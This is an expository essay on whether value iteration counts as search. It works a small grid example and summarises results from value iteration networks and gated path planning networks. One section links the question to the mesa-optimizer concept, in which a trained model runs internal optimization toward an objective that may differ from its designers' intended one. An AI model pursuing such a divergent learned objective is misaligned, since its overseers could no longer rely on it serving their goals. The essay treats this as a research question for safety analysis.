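# Does dynamic programming by repeated local Bellman updates count as search?

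## Value iteration, tree search and the definition of an optimizer

Value iteration is a standard method for working out how to act when each choice affects which choices come later. It is a form of dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. Dynamic programming breaks a large problem into smaller ones and stores their answers for reuse.

A program can apply value iteration to a map by dividing it into a grid of cells and giving every cell a number, initially zero. It then repeatedly recomputes each cell's number using only the numbers in the cells next to it. The update rule doesn't refer to routes, but after enough rounds the numbers stop changing, and a robot that always takes the highest-valued move according to these numbers follows the shortest route to the goal.

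People who agree on every step of value iteration still disagree about whether to call it search. No one disputes that a chess program searches when it generates possible continuations and compares them.

### Markov decision processes and the Bellman update

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (here, the cells where the robot can stand), a set of actions, a reward R(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), the chance that the action leads to state s'. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Stanford CS221's *Search*, a set of lecture slides, similarly describes a state as a summary of the past that is sufficient for choosing future actions optimally.

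A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Unlike a route, it still works if the robot starts somewhere else or strays. The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the robot can expect from there on, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every move of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 if the robot earns it on the next move, 0.9 on the move after that, and 0.81 one move later. The optimal value of a state is the highest value that any policy achieves from it.

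Value iteration reaches the optimal values through a series of guesses. If V_k is the current guess, the next one is

V_{k+1}(s) = max_a [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V_k(s')]

which is the form that Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, also use. The bracket holds what one action is worth if the current guesses about the next states are right: the reward now, plus the discounted average value of wherever the action may lead. The maximum keeps the figure for the best action and discards the others. Resetting one state's value in this way is a Bellman update. One round of updates over every state is a sweep.

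In the standard version, the program keeps separate lists of old and new values so that all states update in parallel. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025), which writes the same equation with costs and a minimum, contrasts this with asynchronous value iteration, which needs only one list. Each new value immediately replaces the old one, and a round can skip some states.

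Value iteration computes each new estimate from earlier estimates, and these converge to the correct values because the discount factor γ is less than 1. Suppose the largest error in the current list of values is e. The rewards are exact, so errors enter an action's estimate only through the discounted values of the next states, and that estimate can be off by at most γe. Taking the maximum over actions cannot increase the largest error. Each sweep therefore reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, whatever values the program started with.

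### Six sweeps over a small grid

A grid of nine cells is small enough to do by hand.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | start | wall | goal |
| **2** | open | wall | open |
| **3** | open | open | open |

The robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall or off the edge leaves it in place. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, and every other move gives 0. Each move has a certain outcome, so the sum in the formula has only one term. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The goal is two columns from the start, but the walls leave only one route, which goes down the left side, along the bottom and up the right side in six moves (A2, A3, B3, C3, C2, C1).

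All values start at 0. In the first sweep, moving up from C2 enters the goal and pays 1, and nothing follows because the task is over, so C2 gets the value 1. From every other cell no move pays anything, and all the old values are 0, so the result is 0 again. In the second sweep C3 has a neighbour worth 1, and moving there is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. B3 still reads the old 0 at C3 and stays at 0. Each further sweep carries the effect of the reward one cell further back along the corridor. Here is the whole value map after each sweep, with the cells in order of their distance from the goal:

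| Sweep | C2 | C3 | B3 | A3 | A2 | A1 (start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.6561 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.6561 | 0.59049 |

The goal cell stays at 0 throughout because no reward remains to be earned there. The worst error falls as expected from the argument about the discount. It is 1 before the first sweep, 0.9 after the first, 0.81 after the second, and 0.59049 after the fifth. The sixth sweep brings it to 0, and a seventh changes nothing.

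The start's value stays at 0 for five sweeps and then jumps to 0.9⁵ = 0.59049 on the sixth. The exponent is five because the robot makes five moves before the one that earns the reward. After k sweeps, a cell's value is the best discounted reward that a robot could collect from there in k moves. A robot cannot reach the goal from A1 in five moves, so 0 is still the correct value for A1 after five sweeps.

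To get a policy, the program computes the bracket for each move once more and picks the move with the largest value. At A1, moving down is worth 0.9 × 0.6561 = 0.59049 and each of the three blocked moves is worth 0.9 × 0.59049 = 0.531441, so the robot moves down. The fifth map would have been enough, because with it moving down is already worth 0.59049 and the blocked moves are worth 0. The same map also works for a robot that starts at B3 or A3, with no further sweeps.

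The program needs six sweeps when it updates all the cells in parallel. If it instead overwrites values as it goes and visits the cells in the order C2, C3, B3, A3, A2, A1, it needs only one. In the opposite order, it still needs six.

The grid is also easier than most problems because its values settle exactly. Suppose the upward move from C2 works only eight times in ten and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The expected reward for that move is then 0.8, and each update adds 0.9 × 0.2 times the old value of C2. Successive sweeps give C2 the values 0.8, 0.944 and 0.96992, which approach about 0.9756 but never reach it. In practice, programmers stop once a sweep changes no value by more than a small threshold.

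### Tree search on the same grid

Tree search starts at the robot's current position, A1, which is the root of the tree, and generates possible futures from there. Four branches leave the root, one for each move, and four more leave each resulting position. At a depth of six moves, the tree contains 4,096 sequences of moves, and exactly one of them ends at the goal. The program scores each sequence and carries the best score back up to the root. A1 gets a score of 0.59049 and the best first move is down, the same results as value iteration. A tree only five moves deep gives A1 a score of 0, as does the fifth sweep of value iteration.

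A sensible program would not grow the full tree. Leaving out blocked moves cuts the 4,096 sequences to 20, and refusing to revisit a cell cuts them to one. The full tree has 5,461 nodes, counting the root, but the robot can occupy only seven cells, so the same cells appear many times. Stanford CS221 uses this kind of repetition to introduce dynamic programming. In its route-finding example, every subtree that begins at the same city has the same minimum cost, because future cost depends only on the current city. The program can therefore compute that cost once and store it, which reduces the exponential tree to a graph with one node per city.

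The version in those slides works by recursion and needs a graph without loops. The grid has loops, since a robot can step from A1 to A2 and back, so a recursive program computing A1's value would first need A2's value, which would need A1's. Value iteration avoids this problem by giving every cell a starting value, even a wrong one. David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe another solution in the textbook section *3.8 Search Refinements*. Their method starts at the goal, works backwards along reversed moves in order of cost, and records each cell's exact cost to the goal. On the grid, this gives 1 for C2, 2 for C3 and so on up to 6 for A1.

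Value iteration needs 36 Bellman updates here, six sweeps over six cells, and each update compares four moves. This saves computation, but on larger problems every sweep also updates cells that the robot may never visit, and the program must store a number for each of them. Tree search examines only what can follow from the present position.

Tree search can also use an estimate, which planning researchers call a heuristic, to decide which branches to extend first. In *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search*, Poole and Mackworth define a heuristic function as an estimate of the cost of the lowest-cost path from a node to a goal, and they suggest finding one by solving a simpler problem. For the grid, that could be the same map without its walls. The estimate for A1 is then two moves, while the true cost is six. The search algorithm A* adds the estimate to the cost so far and extends the path with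 the lowest total. It still finds a shortest route with an estimate this poor, because the estimate never exceeds the true cost.

Dynamic programming can also supply such estimates, even when it stops early. After three sweeps, the grid's value map gives the exact distances from C2, C3 and B3 to the goal, and shows that every other open cell is at least four moves away.

### Why it matters whether this is search

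*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines when a trained model might run an optimization process that nobody programmed into it. The paper calls a system an optimizer "if it is internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function that the system represents explicitly. These elements can be outputs, policies, plans, strategies or the like. A trained model that meets this description is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one its designers trained it on.

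On this definition, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle without running any optimization algorithm. The optimizer was the person who looked through possible designs for one that worked. So the fact that value iteration finds shortest routes doesn't settle whether it is an optimizer.

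Part of the definition fits the grid easily. The objective is explicit: the program stores a reward of 1 for entering C1, and if someone moves that reward to another cell, the same sweeps produce routes to the new cell. There is also an obvious search space, since six cells with four moves each allow 4,096 policies, and value iteration ends with an optimal one. But the program never writes out one of those policies, scores it and compares it with another. It only compares the four moves at one cell, using the neighbouring cells' current values. Hubinger and colleagues count planning algorithms as optimizers on the ground that these algorithms search through possible plans. That describes tree search well, but whether it describes a sweep is disputed.

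Whether Bellman sweeps count as search affects how the definition applies to neural networks that may plan by repeated local updates, such as value iteration networks and gated path planning networks. If sweeps are search, a network that learned to run them on an explicit objective of its own would be a mesa-optimizer, and the concern about what it is optimizing for would apply directly. If they are not, a network could find exactly the same routes and still fall outside the definition.

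The usual alternative to an optimizer in this debate is a collection of heuristics, but the word "heuristic" has two meanings. Hubinger and colleagues expect that much of today's training yields "a network of highly-tuned heuristics", by which they mean learned rules that map situations to actions without planning. In the next paragraph they describe game-playing programs that combine tree search with learned heuristics, where heuristics are estimates that guide the search. Only heuristics in the first sense are an alternative to search. *Searching for Search*, an essay written at the AI safety company Conjecture, draws the same contrast when it raises the possibility that language models use "a giant bag of heuristics" and nothing like search.

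Hubinger and colleagues say that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and in a footnote they call it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent and unsafe objectives that worry them. *Searching for Search* goes further, doubting that anyone knows what "search" means. It says that most people would count A* and Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree from simulated playouts, as search, but that people disagree about natural selection and the gradient descent that trains neural networks.

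There are three proposed answers to whether value iteration counts as search. The first is that repeated Bellman updates are search, done without listing the possibilities one by one. The second is that they are calculation, closer to solving a set of equations than to looking through alternatives. The third is that algorithms of this kind don't fit the division between search and heuristics.

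## How value iteration networks and gated path planning networks find routes

In the nine-cell grid, a programmer supplied the rewards and specified where every move leads. A value iteration network (VIN) learns both in training. It is a neural network that takes a picture of a map, runs a fixed number of local update rounds on it, and outputs a move. Tamar and colleagues (2016) designed it so that each round has the form of a Bellman sweep. In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) kept the repeated local rounds but dropped the Bellman form, and their networks found better routes.

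### From a map image to a move

Tamar and colleagues tested the basic design on square grids where the agent can step to any of the eight surrounding cells. The input is two images the size of the grid. The first has a 1 at every obstacle, the second has a 1 at the goal, and all other entries are 0.

A small convolutional network, which Tamar and colleagues label f_R, turns these images into a reward map. A convolution computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a small window around each cell, using the same block of weights, called a kernel, at every cell. f_R applies 150 kernels, each 3×3 cells, and combines their outputs into one reward per cell. It learns what rewards to assign to walls and goals, rather than having them set by hand.

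The planning part of the network starts with a value map full of zeros. In each round it applies ten more convolutions to the reward map and the value map together, which gives ten new grids of numbers. These grids, or channels, stand for actions. The number at a cell in channel a is an estimate of what action a is worth there, which reinforcement learning researchers call a Q-value. The network then takes the largest of the ten Q-values at each cell, and these maxima form the next value map. In symbols, one round computes

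Q_{k+1}(s,a) = Σ_d [W_R(a,d) R(s+d) + W_V(a,d) V_k(s+d)]

V_{k+1}(s) = max_a Q_{k+1}(s,a)

where d runs over the nine positions in the window, s+d is the cell at that position relative to s, and W_R and W_V are the kernel's weights on rewards and on values.

The network feeds the new value map back in with the same reward map and repeats the round K times. Tamar and colleagues set K to 10 for 8×8 grids, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28, so that information about the goal could reach every cell. As on the nine-cell grid, a cell L steps from the goal needs at least L rounds before its Q-values can depend on where the goal is.

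After the last round, the network selects the ten Q-values at the agent's cell. A final layer takes weighted sums of these ten numbers and converts them into probabilities for the eight moves. The network doesn't use the agent's position until it selects these Q-values, so Tamar and colleagues could compute the values once per map and reuse them for every position.

With suitable weights, a round does the same arithmetic as a Bellman sweep. For example, the channel for moving up can have weight 1 on the reward of the cell above, 0.9 on that cell's value and 0 everywhere else, with matching channels for the other three moves. On the nine-cell grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal C1, the upward channel then computes 1 for C2 in the first round and 0.9 for C3 in the second, as in the hand calculation.

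Starting in the second round, the VIN's value for the goal, C1, differs from the one in the hand calculation. In the hand calculation, the task ended at C1, so its value stayed at 0. The VIN uses the same kernel at every cell, so its transitions cannot make C1 an end point. C1 gets the value 0.9 in the second round, from the move back down to C2, and in the third round C2 rises to 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81. This is still value iteration, but for a slightly different problem, in which the robot can leave the goal and enter it again for another reward.

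Each part of the Bellman update has a counterpart in the network:

| Bellman update | VIN |
|---|---|
| Reward R(s,a) | The reward map from f_R, weighted by W_R |
| Discounted transition probability γP(s'\|s,a) | One weight in W_V |
| Sum over possible next states | Sum over the 3×3 window |
| Maximum over actions | Maximum over the ten channels |
| Current guess V_k | Value map from the previous round |
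| One sweep | One round over the whole grid |
| Choice of the best action | Q-values at the agent's cell, then the final layer |

### What the designers built in and what training sets

Tamar and colleagues built in everything about the order of the computation: the 3×3 window, the maximum, the number of rounds, the use of one set of kernels for all cells and rounds, and the step that selects the agent's cell. Training sets the weights in f_R, the kernels and the final layer. The planning part has only 180 weights (ten channels, each with nine weights on rewards and nine on values), compared with about 4,000 in f_R.

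The trained weights don't have to mean what the right-hand column of the table suggests. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), who introduced a much deeper later version in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, point out that a VIN's transition weights need not be probabilities or add up to one. There is also no separate discount factor. The grid network has ten channels for eight moves, so a channel doesn't have to correspond to any particular move.

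Value iteration's convergence guarantee depends on each action's weights on the next states adding up to γ. Training doesn't enforce that on a VIN's kernels, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the network. It runs its K rounds and stops, whether or not the values have converged.

The shared kernels also can't represent that a move is blocked, because the same weights apply beside a wall and in open space. The learned reward map has to compensate. So a VIN has the form of value iteration, but it solves a problem constructed during training, which can differ from the one on the map.

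### Success on maps outside the training set

For the main experiment, Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 random grids of each size and used an ordinary planning algorithm to find seven shortest routes on each. The network was trained to predict the planner's move at every position along these routes. When it gave the wrong move a high probability, the training procedure traced the error back through the final layer, all K rounds and f_R, and adjusted the weights in all of them. The training labels were only moves and did not include correct values or rewards.

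The test used new grids with random obstacles, goals and starting positions. The agent followed the network's moves one after another, and a run succeeded if the agent reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. Tamar and colleagues trained two other networks on the same task, an ordinary convolutional network with five convolutional layers and a fully convolutional network with three layers. The fully convolutional network's first layer had windows wide enough to span the whole map, so it could use the goal's location however far away the agent was.

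| Grid | VIN | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The VIN, the convolutional network and the fully convolutional network all do well on the smallest grids, but their success rates diverge as the grids grow. Better prediction of single moves does not explain the difference. On 28×28 grids, the fully convolutional network disagreed with the planner on only 9% of moves, compared with 11% for the VIN and 13% for the convolutional network, yet it failed on almost a quarter of the maps.

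Many of the disagreements must be harmless, since a grid often has several equally short routes and the planner's label shows only one of them. If every disagreement made the route fail and they occurred independently, a VIN with an 11% disagreement rate would complete only about one in ten twenty-move routes. Tamar and colleagues explain the difference in success by saying that the VIN's errors fall on less important parts of the route, while the other networks learn the easily predictable moves and miss some that decide whether the agent arrives.

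An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the networks differ in depth. On the largest grids the VIN runs 36 rounds, each of which amounts to a layer, while the other networks have three or five layers. Perhaps any network would learn to find routes if it were deep enough. Tamar and colleagues tested this by untying the weights, giving each round its own kernels. On 16×16 grids the planning part then has twenty sets of kernels, or about 3,600 weights. It can represent everything the original can, because it could still learn the same kernels for every round.

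| Share of the training data | VIN, same weights in every round | VIN, separate weights for each round |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 95.6% |

The original did better with a fifth of the data than the untied version did with all of it, so repeating one rule improves on depth alone. Depth also matters a great deal, since the untied network beat the shallower ones on grids of this size (95.6% against 87.6% and 88.3%). The comparison between the original and untied versions is evidence for the value of repetition more than for the Bellman formula, because both took a maximum over channels in every round.

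In a further experiment the networks learned by trial and error instead of imitating a planner. They received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other move. Training began with goals one step away and moved to more distant ones as performance improved. On new 8×8 maps the VIN reached the goal 90.9% of the time and a convolutional network 86.9%. On 16×16 maps the figures were 82.5% and 33.1%, even though the convolutional network had twice as many training iterations.

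The reinforcement learning result is less secure than the imitation result. In *Value Propagation Networks*, Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018) trained their own VINs with a different reinforcement learning method. They found their best performance consistent with the published 82.5%, but their average over five training runs was 63.6% on the same set of 16×16 maps. On their own larger maps, the average fell to 15.6% at 32×32 and 4.0% at 64×64. A VIN can in principle handle a larger map by running its kernels for more rounds, but the kernels learned in these runs were not good enough for that.

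### Terrain photographs, moving particles and Wikipedia

A network that needs a clean obstacle map has limited use, so Tamar and colleagues also gave a VIN overhead photographs of Mars. Each photograph covered a 16×16 grid, and a cell counted as an obstacle if the ground in it sloped by 10 degrees or more. The network received no elevation data or obstacle labels, so it had to learn from the planner's moves which terrain to avoid. Tamar and colleagues added two layers to f_R for this purpose. The network succeeded on 84.8% of test images. For comparison, an exact planner succeeded on 90.3% when it used the output of a classifier trained on the true obstacle labels.

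In another task, the network had to push a particle with mass and inertia around obstacles towards a goal. Value iteration on a grid cannot solve this directly because positions and forces vary continuously. The VIN planned on a coarse 16×16 version of the scene and passed the values around the particle's position to a second network that chose the forces. After training on 200 scenes, it left the particle an average of 0.35 units from the goal on new scenes, against 0.59 for a convolutional network. On the training scenes the two were closer, at 0.30 and 0.39. For this experiment, Tamar and colleagues initialized the planning kernels to discounted moves on a grid rather than random weights, and then let training adjust them. The kernel for a move to the north-west, for example, started with the weight γ in its top left corner.

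In the Wikipedia task, which has no map, the agent starts on one page and has to reach another by following links, given a query of four sentences from the target page. The site was Wikipedia for Schools, which has over 6,000 pages. Tamar and colleagues' VIN planned on a graph containing only the top two levels of categories, less than 3% of the site. The function f_R gave each category a reward according to how similar its text was to the query, and the links between categories served as fixed transitions. A policy then used the resulting values to choose among the links on the current page.

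When the agent started at the root of the category tree, planning made almost no difference. The VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries, and the same kind of policy without a planner succeeded on 1,025. From random starting pages, the VIN succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries and the policy without a planner on 304. Tamar and colleagues explain that an agent at the root can just follow the categories that resemble the query, while an agent deep in the wrong branch has to go back up first and can't tell this from the text of the pages around it. The explanation is plausible, but the gain is only about one percentage point, and both systems failed on more than 90% of these queries. A preliminary test on the full Wikipedia had mixed results. Compared with the policy without a planner, the VIN's top-ranked link was wrong slightly less often (50.6% against 52.0%), but the right link was missing from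 its top four slightly more often (26.1% against 24.4%).

### The learned reward and value maps

A VIN computes a reward map and a value map before choosing a move, so Tamar and colleagues could plot both for a trained network. On their sample grid, the reward is very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal, and slightly negative everywhere else. A programmer who wanted short, safe routes might well have chosen the same pattern. The values are highest at the goal and rise towards it along paths around the obstacles, so an agent that keeps moving to higher values reaches the goal.

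Training rewarded only the right moves, so the network could have filled these grids with numbers that no one could interpret. Instead, it produced recognizable rewards and values, which is the most direct evidence in the 2016 paper that the trained network plans as its designers intended. However, the picture shows only one map. Tamar and colleagues did not compare the learned values with exact ones across many maps, and values can rise toward the goal without being correct.

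### Replacing the maximum with a gated update

Lee and colleagues began by describing the VIN as a recurrent neural network, which stores a set of numbers, its state, and updates them repeatedly with the same weights. The VIN's state is the value map, and its update is a convolution followed by a maximum. Unlike most recurrent networks, it stores only one number per cell and uses a maximum over channels in place of the smoother functions that such networks normally use.

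Recurrent networks with simple updates are hard to train. The training procedure passes an error signal backwards through the rounds, and each round multiplies it by some factor. Over many rounds the signal tends to shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The standard remedy is the long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM keeps a memory alongside its output and controls both with gates, which are learned functions with values between 0 and 1:

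new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × proposed content

new output = output gate × tanh(new memory)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the forget gate is close to 1 and the input gate close to 0, the memory passes through a round almost unchanged, and so does the error signal on its way back. The gates depend on the current input and the previous output, so the unit can keep its memory in some situations and overwrite it in others.

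Lee and colleagues replaced the VIN's maximum with an LSTM update and named the result a gated path planning network (GPPN). Each map cell has its own LSTM state, which consists of an output and a memory of 150 numbers each. In every round, a convolution combines the previous outputs in a window F cells wide around the cell, and the LSTM uses the result to update that cell's memory and output. In the version Lee and colleagues tested, the convolution reduces the whole window to a single number before the LSTM receives it. All cells and all K rounds use the same weights. The GPPN receives the walls and goal only at the beginning, whereas a VIN adds its reward map again in every round.

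The GPPN keeps the local recurrence of value iteration but drops the explicit Bellman form. Every cell still updates repeatedly from its surroundings by one shared rule, and the network then outputs a move for each position. But the update has no maximum over actions and no channel for each action, and the design doesn't label any of the 150 numbers as a value. If a trained GPPN performs value iteration, it learned to do so in training, because Lee and colleagues did not build it in.

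### Results on 15×15 mazes

Lee and colleagues compared the two designs on random mazes. They generated each maze with a standard algorithm that made every open cell reachable, then deleted each wall with a probability that varied from maze to maze, so the mazes ranged from narrow corridors to almost open ground. They trained the networks on 25,000 mazes, used another 5,000 to choose the best version of each network, and tested on 5,000 more. They scored each network by how often its predicted route had the shortest possible length, across every starting position in a maze. To keep the number of weights comparable, they gave the VIN a hidden dimension of 600 and the GPPN one of 150.

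The agent moved in one of three ways: to one of the four adjacent cells, to any of the eight surrounding cells, or like a simple vehicle, by driving forward or turning 90 degrees. The table gives the percentage of routes that were optimal with each network's best settings of K and F.

| Movement | VIN, 15×15 | GPPN, 15×15 | VIN, 28×28 | GPPN, 28×28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours | 93.9 | 99.2 | 93.0 | 98.3 |
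| Eight neighbours | 96.3 | 98.8 | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| Drive and turn | 98.4 | 99.3 | 93.8 | 99.0 |

The GPPN did better than the VIN in every setting, though only narrowly on small mazes with driving and turning. Its lead grew when the networks had to predict a maze's layout from first-person screenshots of the video game Doom before planning a route. In those mazes, with four-way movement, 94.1% of the GPPN's routes were optimal, compared with 79.0% of the VIN's.

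A larger window lets information travel further in each round, so a network might need fewer rounds. Lee and colleagues trained both designs at 25 combinations of K and F. These are the percentages of optimal routes for four-way movement on 15×15 mazes, with the VIN first and the GPPN second:

| Rounds | F = 3 | F = 5 | F = 7 | F = 9 | F = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 5 | 55.6 / 66.2 | 87.7 / 86.5 | 84.6 / 90.8 | 86.3 / 92.4 | 86.6 / 93.0 |
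| K = 10 | 79.0 / 91.2 | 83.3 / 96.1 | 92.2 / 97.1 | 86.8 / 97.6 | 86.7 / 97.7 |
| K = 15 | 91.3 / 95.3 | 92.9 / 98.1 | 92.7 / 98.5 | 85.4 / 98.3 | 87.6 / 98.8 |
| K = 20 | 93.4 / 97.4 | 93.9 / 98.4 | 91.4 / 99.0 | 86.3 / 99.0 | 85.5 / 99.2 |
| K = 30 | 71.2 / 97.6 | 92.8 / 98.6 | 84.5 / 99.0 | 86.5 / 98.6 | 86.4 / 98.8 |

Both networks do badly with few rounds and a small window. In five rounds with F = 3, information crosses only about five cells, and many routes are longer. The GPPN improves steadily with more rounds or a larger window. It reaches 93.0% with five rounds and F = 11, close to the VIN's best result in the table. A larger window can therefore make up for fewer rounds, which bears on how local the computation is.

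At F = 3, by contrast, the VIN's score rose from 55.6% to 93.4% as K increased to 20, then fell to 71.2% at K = 30. The rise is expected of value iteration, but extra sweeps never make exact value iteration worse, so the fall must come from training. With driving and turning, the VIN failed at large K and F. It scored 22.3% at K = 20 and F = 11, and at K = 30 training diverged for both F = 9 and F = 11, while the GPPN stayed above 98% in all these settings.

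### Amount of training data and unstable training

Lee and colleagues trained both networks on 10,000, 25,000 and 100,000 mazes and found that the GPPN's lead over the VIN was larger when there were fewer mazes. With four-way movement, the lead was 7.5 percentage points at 10,000 mazes, 5.3 at 25,000 and 2.6 at 100,000. A GPPN trained on 10,000 mazes (97.8%) even did slightly better than a VIN trained on 100,000 (97.3%). If the VIN had the right structure built in, it should have closed the gap or taken the lead when examples were scarce, because it would have had less to learn.

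The pattern does not hold for movement by driving and turning. There the VIN came closest with the least data, trailing by half a point at 10,000 mazes and a full point at 100,000. Lee and colleagues suggest that the Bellman structure may not help a network generalize, or that it may help but the difficulty of training a VIN hides the benefit.

There is good evidence for that difficulty. The VIN's performance often rose and fell between passes through the training data. With four-way movement, the GPPN reached 95% optimal routes on the validation mazes after five passes, and the VIN never reached that level. In seven runs of smaller versions of both networks, differing only in their random starting weights, the VIN averaged 85.8% (standard deviation 6.6 points) and the GPPN 98.9% (standard deviation 0.2 points). Differences of a few points between neighbouring VIN entries in the K and F table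 may therefore be chance. Driving and turning was again the exception, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points for the VIN.

Changing the software was enough to lower the VIN's results. When Lee and colleagues released their code, they reran the experiments with newer versions of Python and PyTorch. On the standard four-way mazes, the GPPN's result fell from 99.2% to 99.0%, while the VIN's fell from 93.9% to 83.6% with the same mazes and the same K and F.

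These results are compatible with Tamar and colleagues' finding that a VIN does better when all rounds share their weights, because the GPPN also shares weights across rounds. Together, the two papers support repeating a single local rule. They give less support to taking the maximum over actions, the part of the VIN that comes most directly from Bellman's equation.

Lee and colleagues also ran value iteration with the true transitions and twenty sweeps. It found optimal routes from 94.2% of positions with four-way movement and 85.1% with driving and turning. The misses presumably come from positions more than twenty moves from the goal, since each turn also counts as a move. With twenty rounds and F = 3, the small VIN averaged 97.8% on the driving and turning mazes, well above value iteration's 85.1%. A round of a trained VIN therefore cannot always correspond to one exact sweep of value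 iteration.

To test whether such networks really compute values, Lee and colleagues built the Hyper-VIN, a variant that derives a separate kernel for each cell from the map. Unlike the VIN, it can represent blocked moves correctly, and it could learn exact value iteration. They reasoned that matching the exact algorithm would be some evidence that the network was computing values, and not just acting as a recurrent network with a less interpretable internal representation. But training was too unreliable to settle the question. The Hyper-VIN averaged 75.1% with four-way movement, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points, and 77.6% with driving and turning, both below exact value iteration.

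## The case that repeated Bellman updates are search

On the nine-cell grid, a cell's value after k sweeps was the best discounted reward that a robot could collect from there in k moves. The same holds for any Markov decision process when the values start at zero. A tree search to depth k computes the same number by generating every plan of k moves and keeping the best. The main argument for calling the sweeps search is that, because both procedures always pick the best of the same set of plans, both have searched that set, and value iteration has just done it with less computation.

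### Writing the updates out in full

Take a deterministic problem, where every action leads to one known next state, and set all values to zero. The first sweep gives

V_1(s) = max_a R(s,a)

which is the best reward from a single action. The second gives

V_2(s) = max_a [R(s,a) + γ max_b R(s',b)]

where s' is the state that a leads to and b is an action taken there. R(s,a) doesn't depend on b, and γ isn't negative, so moving the inner maximum to the front leaves the result unchanged:

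V_2(s) = max_{a,b} [R(s,a) + γ R(s',b)]

This is a maximum over all two-action sequences. Repeating the step for K sweeps gives

V_K(s) = max over a_0, …, a_{K−1} of [R(s_0,a_0) + γ R(s_1,a_1) + … + γ^{K−1} R(s_{K−1},a_{K−1})]

with s_0 = s. This is exactly what an exhaustive tree search to depth K computes. If the values start at something other than zero, each sequence gets an extra term, γ^K times the starting value of the state where it ends. A chess program does much the same when it stops at a certain depth and estimates how good the position is.

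When actions have uncertain outcomes, the update takes the inner maximum separately for each possible next state before averaging, so each next state gets its own best action. V_K(s) is then the best expected total over all K-step contingent policies, which are plans whose later moves depend on where the earlier ones led. In the earlier example of a slippery cell C2, where moving up works with probability 0.8, the second sweep gave 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.944. This is the value of the plan "move up, and if you are still at C2, move up again".

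There are far more contingent policies than sequences. If every move on the grid had two possible outcomes, there would be 64 two-step policies (four first moves, and four replies to each outcome) and about 8.5 × 10^37 six-step ones. The sweeps would take only slightly more computation, because each evaluation would average two numbers instead of reading one.

The derivation holds for a value iteration network (VIN) only if the network's weights on values aren't negative, and nothing in a VIN's training ensures this. A maximum becomes a minimum when it moves past a negative weight, so the unrolled formula no longer describes the best of a set of plans. The derivation doesn't apply to a gated path planning network, because its update contains no maximum over actions.

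### What merging paths saves

From A1, tree search compares 4^6 = 4,096 six-move sequences. Value iteration finds the same optimum with 144 evaluations, from six sweeps over six cells with four actions each. Each evaluation covers only one move, so it is fairer to compare the 144 with the 5,460 moves in the tree. The 144 evaluations also give the answers for the other five cells.

The gap between the number of evaluations and the number of possible move sequences grows quickly with the length of the plan. On the 28×28 grids that Tamar and colleagues used, with eight possible moves per cell and 36 rounds of updates, exact value iteration would need 225,792 evaluations, while there are about 3 × 10^32 sequences of 36 moves.

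Value iteration does less work than tree search when different paths lead to the same place. After two moves from A1 the tree has 16 branches, but the robot can be in only three places: ten branches end at A1, five at A2 and one at A3. The robot can reach A2, for example, by bumping into a wall and moving down, in either order. All five branches that end at A2 have four moves left, so they share one best continuation, which tree search works out five times and value iteration once.

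This applies the principle of optimality, which says that whatever the first moves of an optimal plan were, the remaining moves must be optimal from the state they led to. LaValle (2020), in *Discrete Planning*, credits the principle with greatly reducing the computation in many planning algorithms. It lets a program discard plans without examining them. Suppose a plan reaches A3 with three moves left and wastes one. Substituting the best three-move ending from A3 can't make the plan worse, so the program can ignore every plan with the wasteful ending and still find an optimum. Each of the 4,096 sequences is either optimal or contains a move that lost a comparison at some cell. In that sense, the sweeps account for every option in the tree without examining each sequence separately.

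Keller and Helmert (2013), in *Trial-Based Heuristic Tree Search for Finite Horizon MDPs*, treat the tree and its merged version as two forms of one algorithm. Their states include the number of remaining moves, so "A1 with six moves left" and "A1 with five moves left" are different states and the state graph has no loops. A planner can unfold this graph into a tree or work on it directly. Keller and Helmert point out that both versions solve the same class of problems, but the graph version is more efficient because it avoids duplicate searches.

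In those terms, each sweep on the nine-cell grid fills in one layer of the graph. The unfolded tree from A1 has 1,365 points at which the robot must choose a move, and merging duplicates leaves 21. Value iteration updates 36 because it doesn't take the robot's starting cell into account, so it includes 15 that a robot starting from A1 could never reach.

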